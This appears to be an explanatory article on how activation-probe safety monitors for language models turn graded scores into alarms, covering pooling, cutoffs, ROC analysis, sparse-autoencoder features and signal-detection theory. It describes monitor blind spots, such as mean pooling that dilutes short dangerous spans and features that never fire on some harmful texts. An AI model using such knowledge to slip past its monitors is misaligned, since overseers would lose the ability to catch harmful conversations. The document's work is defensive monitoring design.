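# Treating graded internal features as binary detectors in safety monitoring

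## What does a monitor read inside a model, and how does a reading become an alarm?

A safety monitor is a program that runs alongside a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, and raises an alarm when a conversation looks dangerous, for example when someone wants help with a weapon or with breaking into a company's network. Many monitors use only the text, often by giving the conversation to a second language model along with a question about it. This can work well, but it can also double the computing bill. A cheaper kind of monitor uses the numbers that the first model computes while producing its answer. Google now runs monitors of this kind on its language model, Gemini, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work.

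Those numbers vary by degree. One request scores 0.31 and another 0.74, and no score naturally separates harmless requests from harmful ones. Because the alarm either sounds or doesn't, somebody has to pick a cutoff. The monitor then treats a request just under the cutoff the same as a plainly harmless one. What are the benefits and drawbacks of treating a quantity that varies by degree as either present or absent?

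### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of processing stages called layers. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, and adds the result to the token's vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have added (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as the channel through which the model's components exchange information.

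An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. A thousand-token text produces eighty thousand activations in an eighty-layer model, and whoever builds a monitor has to choose which to use. Kramár and colleagues use a single layer from the middle of the model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, after testing an early version of their monitor at different depths. Others join the activations of all layers into one long vector.

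A model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure, so in principle they contain no information about a request beyond what is in the text. Gao (2026) gives a short proof of this in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. Activations can still be more convenient to use than the text, because the model has already processed it extensively and a very simple classifier may be able to use the result.

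### The score

That simple classifier is a probe. The plainest sort, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant called the bias. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights were (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) with a bias of −0.5. The score would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the score.

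The raw score can be any number, positive or negative. Most probes pass it through the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and the 0.6 above becomes about 0.65. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) treat the result as an estimate of the probability that the text is harmful. That estimate may not be accurate, but this doesn't affect ranking or cutoffs, because the sigmoid preserves the order of scores.

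Engineers fit the weights to examples. They run texts through the model, save the activations, label each text harmful or harmless, and adjust w and b until the sigmoid output is near 1 for the harmful texts and near 0 for the rest. The training labels are therefore binary even when the property they describe is graded. To build a probe for "high-stakes" conversations, ones that could lead to serious harm, McKenzie and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10. They then removed every text rated 4 to 7 from both the training and test data. This gives clean labels, but a deployed monitor will also have to score conversations in the middle of the scale.

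A score can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of features. Each feature is a direction in the activations with a strength, and on any given token only a few of the many thousands of features have a nonzero strength. Researchers don't tell the network which properties to find, so they look afterwards at the texts that activate a feature and try to work out what those texts share. It is harder to determine what a feature's strength measures than to compute it. A monitor can use one feature's strength directly as its score, or feed many strengths into a probe.

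Probes need little extra computation because they read activations the model already produces when it runs text through all its layers (a forward pass) to write its next token. These activations are normally "used, then discarded", in the words of Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A separate classifier needs its own forward pass. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even the smaller Gemma 3 4B takes roughly 8 billion, about twenty thousand times as many. Probes add so little computation that a company can use them to score every token of every conversation.

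### From many token scores to one

A monitor that scores every token produces a thousand scores for a thousand-token text. It then combines them into a single score, a step engineers call pooling. There are several ways to do this.

The mean of the token scores is the obvious choice, but it can miss a small dangerous part of a long input, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. If ten tokens in a 10,000-token document score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the mean is 0.1008, which is hard to distinguish from the mean of a harmless document.

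Taking the maximum avoids that, and creates the opposite trouble, since one freak token now decides the score for the entire text. A moving average sits between the two. In the exponential version, each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous average (other splits are possible), and the text's score is the highest value the average ever reaches. Consider two invented eight-token texts:

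| Token scores | Mean | Maximum | Highest moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The text with the single spike ranks as more suspicious when the monitor takes the maximum of the probe's token scores, but the text with three high tokens in a row ranks higher when it takes a moving average. Because the ranking changes with the pooling method even though the probe is the same, a cutoff that suits one method is little help in setting the cutoff for another.

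McKenzie and colleagues also define a score that uses only the last token, one that takes the highest average over a sliding window of fixed length, and weighted averages in which high-scoring tokens count for more or the probe learns the weights. The exponential average suits a monitor that runs while the model is still writing, because the monitor stores only one number and updates it with each new token. It can therefore stop an answer halfway through.

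### The cutoff and the action

Once each text has a single score, the last step is to compare that score with a cutoff. Kramár and colleagues write this as a function that returns 1 if the score is above the cutoff and 0 if it isn't.

A monitor has to turn its score into a yes-or-no decision, because at each moment the model either sends its next words to the user or holds them back. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the documentation for the widely used machine learning library scikit-learn, separates the question of how likely it is to rain tomorrow from the question of whether to take an umbrella. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 0.4 must still either take the umbrella or leave it. The library's default is to cut at a probability of 0.5, which its documentation warns is a poor choice for most uses.

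The operator decides what happens when a score exceeds the cutoff. The system might block the answer, log the conversation for later, call in a human, or escalate, which means passing the case to a slower and better check. If an alarm blocks the answer, a false alarm means that a nurse or a network engineer with an honest question gets a refusal. If an alarm only escalates the case, a false alarm uses some computing time, so the operator can set the cutoff lower. Gao describes what an operator deploys as a score, a rule for combining scores, and a threshold, so the results depend on more than the quality of the probe.

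### Ten prompts, two cutoffs

Suppose a monitor for hacking requests has scored ten prompts, five harmful and five benign. The scores are invented, but the Equifax question is the kind of harmless prompt that looks like an attack. Kramár and colleagues include such prompts in their test data and call them "hard negatives."

| The user asks for | In truth | Score | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
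| Ransomware to lock a hospital's files | harmful | 0.97 | alarm | alarm |
| A program that steals saved passwords | harmful | 0.92 | alarm | alarm |
| An account of how the 2017 Equifax breach worked | benign | 0.86 | alarm | – |
| A fake login page for a real bank | harmful | 0.78 | alarm | – |
| A way into a neighbour's router | harmful | 0.64 | alarm | – |
| A security review of the user's own code | benign | 0.57 | alarm | – |
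| Help with a forgotten password | benign | 0.45 | – | – |
| A short story with a usable break-in method in it | harmful | 0.38 | – | – |
| A sorting function in Python | benign | 0.21 | – | – |
| A soup recipe | benign | 0.09 | – | – |

Every prompt ends up in one of four boxes, depending on what it was and whether the alarm went off.

| | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarm | 4 | 2 |
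| Harmful, no alarm | 1 | 3 |
| Benign, alarm | 2 | 0 |
| Benign, no alarm | 3 | 5 |
| Detection rate | 4/5 = 80% | 2/5 = 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 2/5 = 40% | 0/5 = 0% |

The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of benign cases that do. Each rate is calculated within its own group, so the rarity of harmful prompts in real traffic would not by itself change either one. A cutoff's operating point is the pair of rates it produces. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 removes the false alarm on the Equifax question, but it also misses the fake bank page. With this probe, no cutoff catches all five harmful prompts without a false alarm, because some benign prompts score higher than some harmful ones.

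Every possible cutoff has an operating point. Plotting these points with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis gives the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, whose name comes from wartime radar. Flach (2016), in *ROC Analysis*, describes how to draw it by hand. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the cutoff is so high that nothing raises an alarm. As the cutoff drops past each prompt's score, the curve moves one step up if the prompt is harmful and one step right if it is benign. For the ten prompts, the steps are up, up, right, up, up, right, right, up, right, right, and the curve ends in the top right corner, where everything raises an alarm.

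The area under this curve is the AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Five harmful and five benign prompts make 25 pairs. The two top-scoring harmful prompts each score above all five benign ones, the bank page and the router each score above four, and the short story scores above two. That makes 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. A perfect ranking would have an AUROC of 1, and random scores would average 0.5.

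That calculation doesn't use the cutoff. Moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 changes both rates but leaves all 25 comparisons, and therefore the AUROC of 0.80, unchanged. In an insurance example from scikit-learn's documentation, the most useful cutoff was around 0.02. The classifier with that cutoff has the same ROC curve as the one with the default cutoff of 0.5, but the two label cases differently.

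This also means that an AUROC gives rather little information about how a probe performs at any particular cutoff. A second probe might rank the Equifax question highest, followed by all five harmful prompts and then the other four benign ones. Each harmful prompt outranks four of the five benign ones, so the AUROC is again 20 out of 25, or 0.80. An operator who can accept one false alarm in these ten prompts would prefer the second probe, which then catches all five harmful prompts while the original catches four. If no false alarms are acceptable, the original still catches two and the second probe catches none.

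## Are internal features graded or on-off?

Each of the ten prompts had its own score, so there was always a cutoff that separated one prompt from the next. A sparse autoencoder feature, by contrast, has a strength of exactly zero on most tokens. When the strength is above zero, researchers say that the feature "fires", and the strength can be anything from barely positive to large. Treating the feature as a switch, where firing means the property is present, would make the cutoff easy to choose, because any value just above zero would do. But it would also discard any information the strength carries.

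### What a weak activation means

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a very small language model. One of the resulting features fires on Arabic script, which is convenient to study because a program can check from the characters whether a token is Arabic. Only 0.13% of the tokens in their data were Arabic, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired were. The share was 25% when the feature barely fired and 98% when its strength was above 5.

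Expressed as odds, these percentages show how much evidence each activation strength provides. Without looking at the feature, the odds that a token is Arabic are about 1 to 770. A barely positive activation raises them to 1 to 3, a factor of roughly 260. An activation above 5 raises them to 49 to 1, a factor of roughly 38,000. A weak activation is therefore evidence of Arabic, but about 150 times weaker than a strong one, and treating the feature as on-off would ignore that difference.

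A feature's strength also affects the model's output. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature from the model's computation, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse, especially where the feature had been strong.

To test whether this held more widely, the researchers divided the range of each feature's strength into 11 equal intervals. One of them scored 412 such intervals from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were from features and which from neurons. The stronger intervals fitted the proposed explanation of the feature better. One possible reason is that the autoencoder has learned a direction at a slight angle to the ideal one. This direction overlaps slightly with neighbouring directions, so the feature activates weakly when some other property is strongly present.

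Some of the apparent noise comes from the labels, though. Another feature fires on DNA sequences, and many of its weaker activations were counted as errors because the labels came from a program that searched for unbroken runs of the letters A, C, G and T. When the researchers read a sample of the texts on which the feature and the program disagreed, nearly all were DNA, for example sequences with spaces between the triplets.

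In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) studied a model that sorts news articles into four topics. One feature fires most strongly on phrases about atomic bombs and nuclear weapons. It fires more weakly, at strengths between 1.58 and 2.02, on mentions of troops going to Afghanistan, an attack reported by Israeli media and a threat from Pakistan. A Space Shuttle feature likewise fires weakly on mentions of a European space probe and Star Trek fans, and on the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space.

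Kerrigan and colleagues call this pattern common, but they illustrate it with only two features and didn't measure how often it happens. Their autoencoder may also make it worse, because exactly 8 of its 6,144 features fire on every token, whether or not eight of them fit. Still, the nuclear feature shows that the cutoff affects what a feature detects as well as the number of alarms. With a cutoff just above zero, this feature would detect international conflict in general, and it would need a higher cutoff to come close to detecting what its label describes.

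### Forcing features to be on or off

If weak activations are mostly noise, an autoencoder that can't produce them might have cleaner features. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. An ordinary autoencoder might rebuild an activation as 2.3 times feature A plus 0.4 times feature B. Theirs could only use A plus B, because it set every positive strength to 1 before rebuilding the activation. They trained both kinds on SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, along with a related network called a transcoder, which predicts the output of one of the model's components from its input.

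To measure how interpretable a feature was, the researchers gave a second language model 40 texts on which the feature fired, drawn from across its range of strengths, and asked it to explain the feature. The second model then tried to use its explanation to distinguish 50 new texts on which the feature fired from 50 random texts on which it didn't. The researchers scored its answers with F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and runs from 0 to 1.

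The on-off transcoders matched or beat the graded ones at every layer and every level of sparsity. However, replacing the original component with the on-off reconstruction worsened the language model's predictions more than replacing it with the graded version did.

The gain in interpretability also disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it fires. If nine features score 0.9 for interpretability and each fires on one token in a thousand, while a tenth scores 0.5 and fires on every second token, the plain average is 0.86. The average weighted by frequency is 0.51, because the tenth feature accounts for nearly all the firing. Similarly, in the experiment, the on-off feature that fired most often did so on more than half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, while no graded feature fired on more than 10%. The researchers suspect that the information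 in weak activations had moved into these frequently firing on-off features, and they don't recommend on-off coders for most purposes.

The one exception in the paper's results is the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, where the on-off version scored 0.880 against 0.779 without weighting and 0.801 against 0.658 with it. This was a single training run, while the experiments on the smaller model used three, so it is weak evidence that the problem goes away with size.

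*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a different training method, which penalises features that fire often or together. At layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, the on-off autoencoder had 3,882 features with some recognisable meaning, against 2,540 for a standard graded one, but its average score was lower (0.360 against 0.440). The paper also reports no significant extra loss in reconstruction. That is roughly right compared with the standard type that keeps only the strongest features, but another graded type had a loss 30 times lower at layer 9.

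An autoencoder with on-off features can still represent graded properties. Cho and colleagues suggest that it splits a continuous attribute, such as a colour value, into several on-off features. When they let groups of four on-off units encode one number with 16 possible levels, the reconstruction error fell from 0.0110 to 0.0066 and the number of meaningful features fell from 3,882 to 2,029. This fits the idea that many of the separate features had each encoded part of a graded quantity.

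Both of these experiments build a new description of a model's activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead forced the model's own units to be on or off. They trained small models on Python code while holding nearly all the weights at zero, which makes the computation easier to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they found the few units the model needs. They then restricted each unit to two values, one low and one high, with the threshold halfway between them, and measured how much worse the model did.

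The model often still did the task when some of its units were limited to two values. The results were noisy, but among models with the same number of nonzero weights, larger ones tended to tolerate this change better. Other units didn't seem reducible to two values. One takes three meaningful values, for positions outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. Others have values that increase steadily through the text, which lets the model give more attention to recent tokens.

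The unit that tracks lists also shows how a cutoff inside a model can fail. The model averages a bracket detector over all the tokens so far, and a later step compares that average with a cutoff to determine whether to close one bracket or two. If the detector reads 1 on each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, then after ten tokens one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a cutoff of 0.15 separates them. After forty tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, and the model will close one bracket where it should close two. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, then produced it by lengthening the lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

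### On-off features as inputs to a classifier

On-off inputs work surprisingly well when a monitor feeds thousands of features into a classifier instead of relying on a single feature. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used ready-made autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models to detect toxic text, unsafe instructions and attempts to get around a model's safety training. They added up each feature's strength over all the tokens of a text, set the total to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression (the same kind of classifier as a linear probe) on the results.

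Making the features on-off worked about as well as the best graded alternative tested, which kept only the strongest features on each token and was sometimes slightly ahead. Keeping only the strongest features and then making them on-off could make the results worse. For detecting toxicity in several languages, autoencoder features had an F1 of 0.794 at the middle layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.792 for a probe on the raw activations.

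Strength still carries information here, because it affects which totals pass 1. Ten tokens with a strength of 0.11 each are enough, while a single token with a strength of 0.9 isn't. The classifier's output is also still graded. Gallifant and colleagues show that many on-off inputs can add up to a good graded score. The classifier adds up the weights of the features that are on, so even three features with weights of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 can produce eight different scores, from 0 to 2.3. With 16,000 features or more, the number of possible scores is practically unlimited, and the operator still has to choose a cutoff for the total.

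In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic published *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which included preliminary work on detecting prompts about biological weapons. They trained decision trees, which sort prompts through a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature's strength with a cutoff chosen during training. The small tree they published used features for dangerous pathogens, for turning something into an aerosol and for keeping a pathogen viable. Every cutoff was close to zero, so the tree in effect tested whether each feature had fired.

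The trees were easy to read, but they ranked prompts less well than logistic regression on the same features. One likely reason is that a tree gives every prompt in the same final group the same score. A tree with two levels of tests can give at most four different scores, and the five-level trees used in the comparison can give at most 32. Logistic regression could use the features' strengths and combine far more features. The comparison doesn't separate these two advantages, so we can't tell how much using the strengths helped on its own.

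The same note gives a reason not to treat a feature's strength as an exact measurement. Training an autoencoder usually involves a penalty that pushes feature strengths towards zero. The team trained a classifier on only the part of the activation that the features failed to reconstruct, and it did about as well as one trained on the features. They suggest that the penalty leaves remnants of each feature in that part, but they didn't investigate further.

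### The ceiling set by a silent feature

A monitor can at least detect weak activations. It is a bigger problem when a feature does not fire at all on texts that plainly have the property. The Arabic feature did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the". Quirke and colleagues found an on-off feature for words about searching that had a perfect interpretability score but did not fire on some uses of "search". The score did not reflect these failures because the texts where the feature was inactive were chosen at random, and few random texts contain the word.

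Suppose a feature fires on 60% of harmful texts and 2% of benign ones, and a monitor uses its strength as the score. With a cutoff just above zero, the detection rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. Raising the cutoff can only lower these rates. Lowering it to zero flags every text, because the texts on which the feature doesn't fire all score zero. No positive cutoff can therefore detect more than 60% of harmful texts, even if the operator would accept more false alarms.

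The operator could also raise an alarm on a random fraction of the silent texts. Silent texts make up 400 of 1,000 harmful texts and 980 of 1,000 benign ones. Raising an alarm on a random half of them catches 200 more harmful texts and adds 490 false alarms, which moves the operating point from (0.02, 0.6) to (0.51, 0.8). Other fractions give other points on the straight line from (0.02, 0.6) to (1, 1), which is the last part of the ROC curve.

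This also limits the AUROC. Pair every harmful text with every benign one, and there are four cases:

| Harmful text | Benign text | Share of pairs | Counts towards AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| fires | silent | 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.588 | fully |
| fires | fires | 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 | fully, at best |
| silent | silent | 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.392 | half |
| silent | fires | 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 | not at all |

The maximum is 0.588 + 0.012 + 0.196 = 0.796. In general, the maximum is p + (1 − p)(1 − q)/2 for a feature that fires on a share p of harmful texts and a share q of benign ones.

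Only the second row depends on the strengths. If the feature is purely on-off, the pairs in that row are ties and the AUROC is 0.790. If every benign text that fires is stronger than every harmful one, the AUROC is 0.784, so the strengths hardly affect it. They matter much more if the operator can accept a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%. With a purely on-off feature, the best option is then to sound the alarm on a random one in twenty of the texts that fire, which catches 3% of harmful texts. If the strengths perfectly separate harmful from benign texts among those that fire, the monitor catches 60%.

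A dense probe gives practically every text a different score, so it has no ceiling of this kind. Lowering the cutoff slightly can always catch a few more harmful texts, though perhaps with many more false alarms.

Monitoring more features can raise the maximum detection rate. The Arabic feature did not fire on "al-", but another Arabic feature did. If two features each fire on 60% of harmful texts independently, at least one fires on 84% of them. If they always fire on the same texts, the rate stays at 60%. Adding features can also raise the false-alarm rate, which reaches 4% if each of the two fires on a different 2% of benign texts.

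Longer texts raise both rates too, because a feature has more chances to fire. If tokens were independent, a feature that fires on one benign token in a thousand would fire at least once in 63% of benign thousand-token texts. Real tokens aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but flagging a text whenever the feature fires at least once is still risky for long documents. A higher cutoff reduces these false alarms only if the stray activations are weak.

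Features score zero on some texts partly because of how the autoencoder is designed. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, the network computes a raw score for each feature the same way a linear probe does, then replaces every negative score with zero. Each feature is therefore a linear probe with a built-in cutoff. An engineer could read the raw scores instead, and the texts that were tied at zero would then have different scores. Those scores might not rank harmful texts above benign ones, because nothing in the autoencoder's training requires the negative values to be informative.

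### Sensory thresholds and the shape of the curve

Psychologists have had the same dispute about human senses. In the classical view, a faint sound either crosses a threshold and is heard or it doesn't. Hanover College's teaching page *Signal Detection Theory* defines the threshold in the usual way, as the intensity that a person detects half the time. *Is There a Sensory Threshold?* (Swets, 1961), published in *Science*, discusses whether a sensory threshold exists. According to signal-detection theory, it doesn't, because the senses produce a graded response with random noise, and a person reports a sound when the response passes a criterion that can move.

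Either theory can explain why someone hears a faint tone 60% of the time. To tell them apart, experimenters make the person more or less willing to say "yes" and record the detection rate and the false-alarm rate each time. Suppose that a tone crosses the threshold with probability p, that silence never does, and that a person who has heard nothing guesses "yes" with probability g. Then:

false-alarm rate = g

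detection rate = p + (1 − p)g

As g goes from 0 to 1, these points form a straight line from (0, p) to (1, 1). Experiments produce points on a bowed curve instead, and a chapter from the US National Academies gives this as one reason for rejecting the threshold model.

The slope of a ROC curve at any point is the rise in the share of harmful cases flagged, divided by the rise in the share of benign cases flagged, when the cutoff drops slightly. With a graded score, the cases just below a high cutoff are mostly harmful and those further down are increasingly benign, so the curve starts steep and gradually flattens. Where the curve is straight, this ratio is constant, so the score doesn't separate more suspicious cases from less suspicious ones within that stretch.

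The difference is large in practice. The table compares a pure switch with the rates above and a hypothetical dense probe that has the same detection rate as the switch at a false-alarm rate of 2%. The probe's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for benign and one for harmful texts, with centres 2.3 standard deviations apart.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate, switch | Detection rate, dense probe |
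|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 22% |
| 2% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 63% | 85% |
| 30% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 80% | 99% |

An operator who tested the probe and the switch at 2% would see no difference between them. The probe is better above and below 2%, because its score still ranks texts that get the same output from the switch.

A real autoencoder feature mixes graded and on-off behavior. Its ROC curve is straight to the right of the corner at (0.02, 0.6), because all the texts that don't activate the feature are tied at zero. To the left, the shape depends on whether strong activations are more reliable than weak ones. If they are, as with the Arabic feature, that part of the curve bows upwards and a cutoff well above zero is worth considering. If that part is straight, the feature really is on-off. Checking this takes a lot of benign text, because a sample of 1,000 benign texts gives only about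 20 false alarms for estimating the left-hand part.

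## How does signal-detection theory place the cutoff?

A ROC curve shows every operating point that a score can produce, but a monitor has to run at one of them. Signal-detection theory has two rules for choosing that point, one for operators who have a limit on false alarms and one for operators who can say how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Both rules start from the same model of the scores.

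### Two overlapping bell curves

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the model with pressure in the eye, a sign of glaucoma. In their simplified figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes have pressures from 10 to 50. A reading of 5 must therefore come from a healthy eye and a reading of 45 from a diseased one, but a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either.

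For a probe, the standard version of the model has benign scores following a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Harmful scores follow a bell curve of the same width with a higher mean, d′. This number, pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, a cutoff at c produces

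false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

detection rate = 1 − Φ(c − d′)

The probe and the texts determine d′, while the operator chooses c. Michael Landy of New York University, in Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, describes this separation as the main benefit of the theory. It lets someone work out whether two monitors differ in ability or only in where their cutoffs are. If z is the inverse of Φ, then

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

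Swets and colleagues give an example from breast cancer screening. A radiologist who acts when the probability of cancer exceeds 5% might detect 80% of cancers with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the cutoff to 2% might raise these rates to 95% and 50%. The formula gives a d′ of 1.68 for the first pair of rates and 1.64 for the second, so the radiologist is about equally good at distinguishing cancer from non-cancer with either cutoff.

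In this model the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), so a probe with a d′ of 2 has an AUROC of about 0.92, and a better one with a d′ of 3 has an AUROC of about 0.98.

| | d′ = 2 | d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 37% | 75% |
| Detection rate at 0.1% false alarms | 14% | 46% |

Despite its AUROC of 0.92, this probe misses most harmful cases at either false-alarm rate. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires a cutoff of 2.33, which is already above the average harmful score of 2, and a rate of 0.1% requires a cutoff of 3.09. The better probe's AUROC is only 0.06 higher, but it catches more than three times as many harmful cases at the 0.1% rate. Catching 90% of them at that rate would require a d′ of 4.37, or an AUROC of 0.999. These figures assume that scores follow bell curves, so real probes may do better or worse.

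### From radar to psychology

Signal-detection theory grew out of the problem of finding faint radar echoes in noise, which Lawson and Uhlenbeck covered in *Threshold Signals* (1950). In *The theory of signal detectability* (1954), Peterson, Birdsall and Fox treated this as a decision problem in which an observer receives a voltage that varies over time and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. They worked out the best way to make that decision in several cases.

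Tanner and Swets applied this theory to people watching for a faint light in *The human use of information* (1954), published in the same issue of the engineering journal. In two experiments, their observers tended towards the behaviour that would maximise their expected gain. Two months later, Tanner and Swets brought the idea to psychologists in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*. Green and Swets wrote the standard textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, in 1966.

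Later experiments found that when signals become rarer or the rewards change, people consistently move their criterion toward the ideal but not far enough, as Landy describes. They do especially badly when one of the two possibilities is very rare. Safety monitors usually face this situation, which is a good reason to calculate the cutoff instead of setting it by feel.

### Spending a budget of false alarms

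Suppose an operator is choosing which scores should raise an alarm and wants to catch as many harmful cases as possible without exceeding the false-alarm rate they can tolerate. The table divides the scores of the probe with a d′ of 2 into five bands.

| Score | Share of benign cases | Share of harmful cases | Harmful share ÷ benign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 0.13% | 15.9% | 118 |
| 2 to 3 | 2.1% | 34.1% | 16 |
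| 1 to 2 | 13.6% | 34.1% | 2.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 34.1% | 13.6% | 0.4 |
| Below 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.05 |

Raising an alarm on more bands increases both detections and false alarms. The top band offers the best ratio of the two, adding 15.9 percentage points to the detection rate and only 0.13 to the false-alarm rate. The ratio gets worse with each band down the table. The operator should therefore start at the top and add bands in order until the false-alarm rate reaches the acceptable limit.

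The last column is a coarse version of the likelihood ratio. For a single score x, this ratio is the height of the harmful curve at x divided by the height of the benign curve at x. It is also the slope of the ROC curve where the cutoff equals x. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best rule within a false-alarm limit is to raise an alarm wherever the ratio exceeds some constant k, with k just high enough to keep false alarms within the limit.

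The proof compares this rule, A, with any other rule, B, that stays within the same limit. Scores that both rules flag don't affect the comparison. Because A reaches the limit and B doesn't exceed it, the scores that only A flags contain at least as large a share of the benign cases as the scores that only B flags. The harmful share is more than k times the benign share at every score that only A flags, and at most k times the benign share at every score that only B flags. A therefore catches at least as many harmful cases as B.

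With two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio always rises with the score, so "ratio above k" means the same as "score above a cutoff". The operator can find that cutoff from benign cases alone, by taking the score that only 1% or 0.1% of them exceed. This is useful for monitoring because ordinary traffic contains plenty of benign text and real attacks are hard to collect.

However, the rule doesn't help choose the limit. Swets and colleagues recommend it for situations where someone can state that, for example, a 10% false-alarm rate is acceptable and anything higher is intolerable. Few operators have such a clear boundary. A limit of 1% also gives the same cutoff whether one request in a hundred is harmful or one in a million.

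### Putting a price on mistakes

The second rule uses the base rate and the costs of mistakes. Suppose a request has score x. If the monitor raises an alarm, the expected cost is the probability that the request is benign times the cost of a false alarm. If it doesn't, the expected cost is the probability that the request is harmful times the cost of a miss. The monitor should raise an alarm when that is the cheaper option, which is when

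P(harmful given x) / P(benign given x) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

By Bayes' theorem, the left-hand side equals the likelihood ratio times the harmful share of all traffic divided by the benign share. Moving the shares to the other side gives the cost rule: raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = (benign share / harmful share) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

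Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. An appendix from the National Academies derives it with calculus instead, by finding the cutoff where a small move in either direction no longer lowers the total cost. On the ROC curve, this cutoff is the point where the slope equals β.

To turn β into a cutoff, divide the height of one bell curve by the height of the other. The likelihood ratio is e^(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β, taking logarithms and solving for x gives

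cutoff = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the two means, where the curves cross. The second term raises the cutoff when harm is rare and lowers it when misses have serious consequences.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Then β is 9,999 × 1/1,000, or about 10, and the cutoff for the probe with a d′ of 2 is 1 + 2.30/2 = 2.15. The false-alarm rate is about 1.6% and the detection rate is 44%. The rarity of harmful requests alone would raise the cutoff by 4.6, from 1 to 5.6, but the greater weight on misses lowers it by 3.5. Landy describes airport baggage screeners as facing the same two pressures, since bombs are very rare and missing one is disastrous.

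The next table gives the weighted total of errors per million requests, 100 of them harmful, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 1,000.

| Cutoff | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 14% | 1,000 | 86.2 | 87,200 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 10,000 | 62.8 | 72,800 |
| 2.15 | 1.6% | 44% | 15,700 | 56.0 | 71,700 |
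| 1.64 | 5% | 64% | 50,000 | 36.1 | 86,100 |
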